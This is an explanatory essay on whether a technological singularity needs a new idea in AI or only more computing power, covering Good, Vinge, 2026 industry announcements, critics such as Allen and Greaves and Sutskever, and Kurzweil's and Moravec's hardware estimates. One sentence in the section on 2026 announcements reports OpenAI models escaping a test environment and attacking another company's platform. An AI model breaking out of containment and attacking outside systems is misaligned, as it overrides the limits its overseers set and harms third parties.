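# Does the singularity depend on a breakthrough in artificial intelligence, and why was AI research slow for so long?

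## What the singularity is, and where AI enters the argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast that older ways of forecasting fail. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in the 1950s. Science-fiction writers later adopted it, as did the heads of several large artificial intelligence (AI) companies in 2026. In most versions of the idea, AI is the main driver of the change.

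Many accounts of the singularity rest on measurable trends, above all the falling price of computing. The main objection is that cheaper computing doesn't by itself produce software as intelligent as a person. Critics argue that this decisive step needs a discovery that follows no trend, and they point to how slowly AI research moved for most of its history.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few lines there:

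1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

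Good didn't spell out why an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. People designed the first one, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. That seems reasonable as long as a better machine is achievable. The step from better machines to an explosion is less certain. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages only a 5 per cent improvement, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but the machines level off at about 21 per cent better than the first.

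The argument is also conditional, since it starts with an ultraintelligent machine already built. Good held that to build one, designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and much of the paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. Yet he also guessed that a very large artificial neural network (a web of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) could learn meaning for itself through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Its builders would have to choose the right parameters, but they would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. Good can therefore be quoted in support of both the view that AI is waiting for a new idea and the view that size and training are enough.

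Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date. This doesn't weaken his conditional argument, but it suggests that building one was harder than it seemed.

### Vinge's definition

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word popular. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he defined the singularity as the change caused by technology creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Those entities would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, on ever shorter time scales. Vinge compared this to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through what-ifs in their heads. He thought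 minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals, and that the old models of the world would then be no use.

Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently meant only the ever-faster progress of ordinary technology, which Vinge did not count as the singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

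Vinge described what that disappointing world would look like. Computer hardware stops improving some time in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work that further improvement needs. People own immensely powerful machines, but nothing "wakes up". He supposed that they would probably think of it as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. So a society can be very rich and full of computers and still fail his test. His test doesn't mention AI, though, and he thought that networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology might also produce superhuman intelligence.

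### Hardware, software and the step past human level

Vinge based his estimate of the singularity's date on progress in computer hardware, which he described as an "amazingly steady curve". He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Even the hardware half of the argument was less certain than the curve suggests, because nobody knew how much computing power would match a human brain. Vinge reported that at an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority believed the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

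Vinge had no such curve for software. He expected "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The argument that the singularity needs a breakthrough comes from this lack of a trend in software. Progress in hardware and software has since become harder to separate. Modern AI systems are built around neural networks, and a computer adjusts a network's millions or billions of internal numbers during training, so more computing power can now produce better software without anybody writing it.

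Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence, which Good called ultraintelligence, goes far beyond the best human minds. Good's argument starts from superintelligence, but he thought the step from AGI to superintelligence was short. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but added that anyone who could build it could "fairly probably" get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Vinge also had little doubt that more intelligent machines would soon follow the first human-equivalent one.

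If they were right, nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching AGI, which is why arguments about breakthroughs mostly concern AGI. But neither of them did much to prove this, and one of Vinge's own distinctions is evidence against it. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. More hardware could plausibly produce the weak version, but Vinge doubted that it could produce the strong one. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight.

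A singularity might also start with a machine below human level. Good had made the same argument in a 1959 report, which Stafforini excerpts in a collection of quotations. In that version, the machine only has to be "good enough" to start designing a better one. A system that was excellent at AI research and poor at much else could meet that condition without being AGI.

### The announcements of 2026

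In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun, but they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

By January, Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, had already told a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He described it as a point of no return at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, which is close to Vinge's meaning. About a month later, he wrote in a post that a social network for AI agents showed "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). By the end of July, he was basing the claim on AI being "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That is a much lower standard, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

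Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." To understand what he means, one has to go back to his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, summarizes the essay's view as a gradual transformation in which ever better AI becomes routine, and contrasts it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's picture of an unmistakable break. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was not yet talking about completely automated self-improvement at the time of the essay. The ABC7 News report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but that is the reporter's explanation, and the Altman remarks quoted in the report contain no definition.

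Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, was the most explicit in his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, which he printed in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026). He described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology as a whole until people find it hard to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of its beginning. He quoted Vinge in support, but his own wording emphasizes the pace of progress, which is closer to von Neumann, and leaves open whether the systems behind it are more intelligent than people. His evidence is at least relevant, because it concerns research. He cited AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, and viruses that researchers used AI to design from scratch.

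"We're at the foothills of the singularity," Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Google's developer conference in May. He later explained to Semafor that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still placed AGI in the future, perhaps four years away or less, so he cannot have been using "singularity" to mean what happens after superintelligence arrives.

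People outside the AI laboratories also used the term loosely. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stripe's new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year and that the number of firms incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled. These figures are striking, but Vinge would have counted them as technical riches rather than a singularity.

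Some of those who objected offered their own definitions. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Much of the July talk had been prompted by an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company's platform. Jackson did not think this met his definition, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that Altman's essay never defines the word.

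Good's version of the idea can at least be checked, by looking at whether machines design their successors without people. They were not doing so in August. Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, although AI was beginning to automate parts of the work.

### Two meanings of "breakthrough", and three claims

Even if the announcements of AGI are right, or soon will be, they would show when it arrived but not whether it came from new ideas or bigger machines. The word "breakthrough" tends to blur this distinction. Vinge used it for the event itself, writing that science "may achieve this breakthrough by several means". In that sense the arrival of AGI is a breakthrough however it comes about, so saying that an AI singularity needs one is close to a tautology.

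The critics use "breakthrough" more narrowly, to mean a new idea or method that more computing power, data and engineering would not have supplied. A new learning method might still leave AGI far away, and AGI might arrive without any new idea. Vinge imagined the second case, with researchers surprised because they were "just tweaking some parameters". It is clearer to use "breakthrough" only for the new idea, and to call the other event the arrival of AGI.

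With the word fixed, the thesis that the singularity depends on an AI breakthrough comes apart into three claims:

1. A singularity requires AI, and no other technology would do.
2. Reaching that AI requires a new idea.
3. AI's slow history shows that nobody can schedule such ideas.

People usually assert these claims together, but any one of them could be true without the others. Suppose brain implants and genetic engineering lead nowhere, so that only AI can bring about a singularity. Suppose also that laboratories reach AGI by enlarging the systems they already have, and that progress was slow for decades because researchers needed faster chips. The singularity would then depend on AI but not on a new idea, and we could learn nothing from the slow history about scheduling ideas.

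Even if AGI requires a new idea about how machines learn, the singularity might not depend on it, because biologists might raise human intelligence far enough to start the runaway without it. Past ideas in AI might also turn out to have come at a fairly regular rate, given how few people were working on the problem and how weak their computers were.

Alternatively, the critics may be right that ideas have arrived at random with long gaps between them, but the last idea AGI needs may have been published some years ago without anyone recognising it. In that case only engineering would remain, and the slow pace of past ideas would no longer matter. Other routes to a singularity could also be open.

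A critic needs all three claims to conclude that hardware trends cannot date the singularity. If another technology could bring about the singularity, AI's troubles need not delay it. If known methods are enough, AGI may well arrive when the hardware trend predicts. If new ideas come at a steady rate, they have a trend of their own. The claim about history is the easiest to get wrong, because slow progress can still be steady. Even together, the three claims don't establish whether the singularity is far off, since an idea that nobody can schedule might be fifty years away or already in somebody's draft.

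## The case that AI needs a new idea, which no trend can deliver

In 1998, the futurist Alexander Chislenko imagined that researchers could already model the mind of a small insect, and that forty years later they had a million times as much memory and processing speed. He thought they would get only a large number of very fast insects. The example resembles Vinge's dog, but Chislenko's point was about research, because faster machines don't improve the design of the minds that run on them. Better designs have to come from people, who are slow, or from programs that imitate evolution by varying many candidate designs and keeping the best ones. Chislenko saw great promise in artificial evolution, but he expected it to be too slow for some jobs, such as spaceship controls, and too risky for others, such as nuclear power plant software.

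Chislenko also distrusted trend lines in general. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Children don't keep growing at that rate, so the extrapolation fails. He suspected that forecasters tend to focus on whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting one at the time. They had earlier focused on population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by the 1990s they were focusing on computer memory and speed.

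The insect example is right about a fixed program, which just does the same thing sooner on a faster machine. But the builders of a neural network can enlarge it and train it again, and the larger network may learn things the smaller one couldn't. Whether AI needs a new idea therefore depends on whether a larger network, trained the same way, would still lack something essential.

### Lanier on software

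The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted the hardware trend but denied that better software would follow from it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in 2000, he noted that computing power at a given price doubled about every year and a half, and he expected a computer a million times faster than his own to be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. He called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programmers could not write much better software as their computers got much faster.

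His favourite example for non-technical people was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. In 2000, on a laptop that was better in every respect, it had to run overnight. In the same Edge essay, Lanier gave several reasons for such cases:

- Many programs need disproportionately more time as their problems grow. If the time grows with the square of the problem's size, a machine a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger in the same time. If the time doubles with every item added, it can handle only about twenty more items.
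- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck.
- Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend ever more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes.
- Faster chips push companies to release new versions quickly, which leaves programmers little time to make things easier for those who come after them.

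Lanier also had little hope for either of Chislenko's sources of better designs. Human researchers had spent decades trying to give computers common sense and, in his view, had then given up without admitting it. More than ten years of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general.

The laptop is weaker evidence than it looks, because it held far more data than the older machine, so the program did more work overnight than it had once done in an hour. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and language translation, the examples closest to AI, had improved. His deeper complaint was that ordinary software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, and so has to be perfect in a world that runs on statistics. That describes programs that people write line by line, but it fits neural networks less well, since they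 learn statistical patterns from examples and usually give an answer even to inputs that were not among those examples. Present-day critics concentrate on whether those answers are any good.

### Allen and Greaves's three routes

Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves turned the complaint about software into a full argument in October 2011. Their article, Allen and Greaves's *The Singularity Isn't Near*, was a reply to Kurzweil, who had forecast a singularity for 2045. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), later broke the argument into steps. (AI Impacts is a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive.) Slightly condensed, they are:

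1. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Duplicating a brain is unlikely by 2045, because it too requires understanding that nobody has.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from it and is not speeding up enough.
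6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Allen and Greaves argued that neuroscience had only begun to explain human thought, so a 2045 date would require a massive acceleration in progress, and they saw no sign of one. They described brain research as irregular, with long stretches of laboratory work and occasional flashes of insight, such as the discoveries that connections between neurons can strengthen for long periods and that the brain can reorganise itself. "Truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted," they wrote, and they thought the same of nuclear fusion and cancer research.

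Allen and Greaves also gave a reason to expect progress to get harder, which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. They concluded that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, they argued, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They said that hundreds of attempts to simulate groups of neurons had run into the same difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson thought this argument was confused. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, published on Overcoming Bias, he replied that people need to understand a system only to know which details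 they can leave out. Anyone can play a recording of a song without understanding music, because the recording holds enough detail. Hanson argued that with enough computing power, people could include all the details of a brain and simulate it by brute force.

If Hanson is right, better hardware would do much to open one of the three routes, and the argument requires all three to be closed. But his comparison assumes that we already know what to record. Sound engineers know that a record of changing air pressure captures what a listener hears, but it is less clear which physical properties a brain scan would have to capture. Finding out may take some of the understanding that Allen and Greaves said was missing. Hanson's partial answer was that brains process signals, and a good signal processor has to be insensitive to most of the other activity inside it, so most of the physical detail probably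 doesn't matter.

The fifth step, on building AI from scratch, has held up worst. Allen and Greaves held that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, so such understanding can't be necessary in principle. AI companies rely on training instead, much as Good had guessed. Without a theory of human thought, they have produced systems that write software and solve hard mathematical problems. The critics can still say that such systems will never reach AGI, but they can no longer base that claim on the state of neuroscience.

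AI Impacts made a criticism that applies to every route. Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the goal distant, but they gave no comparable measures of the two, and other people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. Without such measures, nobody can tell whether slow progress will reach a given point by a given date.

Suppose the complexity brake makes each level of understanding take twice as much work as the one before, while the amount of research doubles every ten years. Researchers would still reach one new level every decade. They would need thirty years to finish if three levels remain, and three centuries if thirty remain. Allen and Greaves did not estimate how many levels remain or how fast the work increases, so their brake is compatible with either outcome. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) objected instead that Allen had not addressed the arguments of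 his own 2005 book.

### What the AAAI panel thought was missing

By 2025, the argument was mostly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn chiefly by predicting text. Early that year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025).

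The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. It also found large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

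Continuous learning is the clearest example of something that size alone would not supply. A company normally trains a model, fixes its internal numbers and then releases it. The model can use what a user gives it, but the conversation doesn't change those numbers. A model ten times larger would know more when released but, like Chislenko's insect, would be just as fixed afterwards. The remedy may not have to be a new idea, though. Engineers can store notes from past conversations and feed them back to the model, or retrain it often on what it has done. If such methods work well enough, continuous learning will have been an engineering problem, which the trends in computing and spending may be enough to solve.

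One argument for a new idea is that text and video leave out much of what an AI could learn by acting in the physical world. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), makes this argument in a chapter on "embodied AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts through a body such as a robot. According to the chapter, text contains plenty of explicit facts but leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume everybody shares. Video shows what happens but gives a passive viewer no practice in acting. An agent with a body can push something, see what follows and correct its idea of what causes what. On this view, more text and video would not supply what is missing. But AAAI (2025) also accepts that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes and effects. It sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots, and allows that researchers might already have some, or even most, of the building blocks.

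AAAI also surveyed researchers, and the result is now the standard evidence that the critics are not a fringe. About 76 per cent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. A little over half were in North America.

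Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76 per cent may be a share of a group much smaller than 475, made up of people with a particular interest in AGI. For example, slightly over 55 per cent (about 260 people) took the questions on reasoning, and only 31 per cent (about 150) took those on embodied AI. The wording is also broad. TechSpot described the question as being about adding more computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could cover much more than that. Someone who thought AGI needed a completely new kind of machine could give the same answer as someone who thought it needed one modest addition to language models.

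The answers on reasoning suggest what many of these researchers had in mind. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and nearly 62 per cent of those who answered chose at least half. Symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, works with explicit statements and rules, as in formal logic. It is unclear what half would mean in practice, but most respondents evidently did not expect larger neural networks to be enough by themselves. Symbolic methods are attractive because they can guarantee a correct conclusion from correct premises. The panel's chapter on reasoning described what language models do as "plausible" reasoning, which has no such guarantee.

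AAAI published these responses in March 2025, so the respondents had not seen the mathematical results that Clark later cited as evidence of a singularity. Some of them might answer differently now. Even those who doubted scaling could still have expected someone to find the missing idea within a few years.

### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever, who helped establish the approach he now doubts, made the most detailed recent case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever was a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and worked on both AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern boom in 2012, and the language model GPT-3. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

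Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies could be confident of getting a better model by putting more data and computing power into a larger network. Companies loved this, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas they could not get a new idea just by telling researchers to find one. But the supply of text is finite. He thought that making existing systems a hundred times bigger would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

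His main reason was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They do very well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models were like the first, only more so. Companies collect every programming problem they can find, generate more variants and train on all of them. He suspected they also choose training tasks with the public tests in mind, which would explain why the models are less useful than their scores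 suggest.

One reply is that people aren't learning from so little, because evolution may have built in much of what they need. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours would then be drawing on hundreds of millions of years of evolved vision and movement. Sutskever accepted this for driving but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anybody for them. People learn these reliably too, which he took as a sign that they have a better way of learning in general. This seems a good argument against a built-in talent for programming itself, but it is less decisive against the possibility that evolution built in more general abilities, such as language and planning, that people use when they program.

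Sutskever also discussed value functions, a more limited improvement that helps show what would count as a breakthrough. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, sometimes over many thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. In the simplest version, the model learns nothing until the end, when the training process applies the one score to every step. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who has just lost a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but he added that a model could do the same things without one, only more slowly. Enough extra computing power could therefore replace a value function. Better generalisation would be a breakthrough in the stricter sense only if no realistic amount of computing power could replace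 it. Sutskever believes this is the case but did not demonstrate it.

He didn't say what the missing principle was. He told Patel that he had many opinions about it, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He believes it exists because people learn so well. He acknowledged that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would be another obstacle. A minority at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described suspected the same, and if they were right, part of the shortfall would be in hardware.

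Even if Sutskever is right about how models learn, they might still reach AGI. The first student is an excellent competitive programmer, even if he is a poor learner. Patel suggested that companies could widen the range of training tasks beyond programming contests. A model given the first student's 10,000 hours of practice in every kind of intellectual work might do all of it well, even if it learned inefficiently. Sutskever's objection would then apply mainly to work that nobody can turn into practice tasks in advance, such as a new job or an original research problem. For an intelligence explosion, the subject that matters most is AI research. Much of it consists of programming and experiments that a computer can score, so a model that learns like the first student may do that part well. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to practise in that way.

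Sutskever does not seem to have changed his position since then, although he now wants much more computing power. In July 2026, Nvidia invested a reported 5 billion dollars in SSI and agreed to supply the company with its next generation of chips. Yu Yang's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余杨, 2026) reported that SSI's computing resources would grow about tenfold. It quoted Sutskever as saying that the company had research worth scaling, and reported that he still thought the returns from the existing approach were diminishing. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon reveal its product.

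Sutskever had told Patel that a new idea needs surprisingly little computing power to get started. AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors. The team behind the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, needed no more than 64 for any experiment in 2017, which Sutskever thought equal to perhaps two current ones. If the next idea is similar, researchers have for years had enough computing power to discover it, and nobody can predict from hardware trends when someone will. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So computing power may still determine how soon the field recognises a good idea, even if it can't produce one.

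Sutskever estimated that AI would be able to learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, in five to twenty years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He gave no curve or calculation for this, and so wide a range is about what one would expect from someone waiting for an idea. But the whole range falls within the period in which Allen and Greaves thought human-level AI unlikely, and it ends in the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity.

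## The case that growing computing power is enough

Kurzweil made his forecast by extrapolating past trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that these trends would continue because people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next, which speeds up progress. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones, so each generation helps them reach the next one sooner. Companies also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

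Progress in any one technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then very fast, then nearly flat. Kurzweil argued that engineers then move to a different technology and overall growth continues. He counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of them. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that 1,000 dollars bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

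He also gave a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil made two assumptions:

- Power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *aW*.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power: d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

Together they give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, both quantities grow faster still.

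Most of this depends on the first assumption. Kurzweil thought it conservative, because separate inventions usually multiply each other's effects. But if knowledge has diminishing returns, so that engineers need four times as much of it to double a computer's power, the same equations make power rise by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. This is one way to express Allen and Greaves's complexity brake mathematically. The record of the twentieth century favours Kurzweil's assumption for hardware, but we can't infer from it whether the same relationship holds for knowledge about minds.

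### Kurzweil's replies to his critics

Kurzweil argued that the overall course of technology can be predicted even if single inventions cannot. He wrote that each point on his graphs represented "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such chaotic events produced smooth trends. In his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves, he compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very precisely even though nobody can say where one molecule will be in a minute.

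The comparison with gas molecules works well for the price of computing. Thousands of engineers work on circuits, manufacturing and memory, and one failure hardly affects overall progress. It works less well if AGI needs one particular idea, because we can't predict from averages when a given molecule will hit the wall of its container. Kurzweil's reply would succeed if many different ideas could each lead to AGI. In hardware, he could point to dozens of projects already competing to replace flat chips, but it is harder to show that software has as many alternatives.

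In *One Half of an Argument*, his answer to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that sufficient hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, but denied that software was standing still. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

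Lanier had also warned against extending trends, noting that dinosaurs did not keep getting bigger. Kurzweil replied that a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas more computing for the same money is always an advantage, so people always have a reason to pursue it. That is also a fair answer to Chislenko's giraffe example, although a strong incentive doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

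Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. His evidence was that three or four of his employees could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He also estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, in 24 years programmers would become 16 times more productive and hardware about 17 million times better. So by his own figures, Lanier's gap between hardware and software remains and grows a millionfold in a generation. This would be a serious problem for Kurzweil if people had to write an intelligent program by hand.

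Kurzweil thought they would not have to, for two reasons. One was that researchers could copy the brain's methods. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound, and a speech recogniser using these models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modelling all of the brain's several hundred regions in detail.

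The other reason was that programs could learn. Kurzweil worked on pattern recognition, where researchers set up a neural network or a similar system and let it organise itself from examples. The result can be far more complicated than anything its designers wrote. He thought the brain developed in the same way, with the genome specifying a fairly simple starting point and experience supplying much of the rest. He estimated that the human genome contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and that a description of the brain's connections would take a million times as much.

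This is a good argument that the design of a learning machine can be short, but a short design can still be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. Learning has turned out to be the better of Kurzweil's two bets. He insisted that "the brain is not one big neural net" and expected engineers to combine different methods from hundreds of regions, whereas today's language models are much closer to one big neural net. But in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he also predicted that by the second decade of the century computers would be able to read and understand documents, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, which is not far from how companies now train language models.

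Kurzweil expected brain-equivalent hardware for 1,000 dollars by about 2020 and the software by around 2030. So even he did not think hardware alone would be enough, but he thought the other ingredients were improving along trends of their own.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Any forecast of this kind needs a target for the hardware. Moravec, whose estimate most participants at the 1992 workshop had accepted, later published a full calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and in a book chapter, *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

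1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It processes about ten such images per second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
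4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step assumes that a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Measuring size by the number of neurons would change the answer considerably. By Moravec's figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, which would give 10¹² instead.

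Moravec also assumed very efficient software. His figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and he conceded that this is probably too few to simulate one, since a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating each cell. He therefore assumed that somebody, or some learning process, could find those programs.

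Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This check adds little support, because if the estimate had been a hundred times higher, one could just as easily have supposed that Kasparov was using one three-thousandth.

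Later estimates are mostly higher. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The most thorough study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there was an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

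Nvidia's current AI chip, the Rubin, falls within the same range. It runs faster when it stores each number less precisely, and AI systems can often work with low precision.

| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, Moravec | 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, Carlsmith (more likely than not enough) | 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| One Rubin chip, 32-bit numbers | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| One Rubin chip, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
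| One Rubin chip, 8-bit numbers | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |

The comparison is rough because an instruction on a 1990s computer is not quite the same as one of these arithmetic operations, but a single chip now roughly matches Moravec's estimate at high precision and Kurzweil's at low precision. Moravec's price forecast was close for one made more than twenty years in advance. He expected machines of this power to cost about 1,000 dollars sometime in the 2020s, and according to Carlsmith, a chip capable of about 10¹⁴ operations per second cost around 10,000 dollars in 2020.

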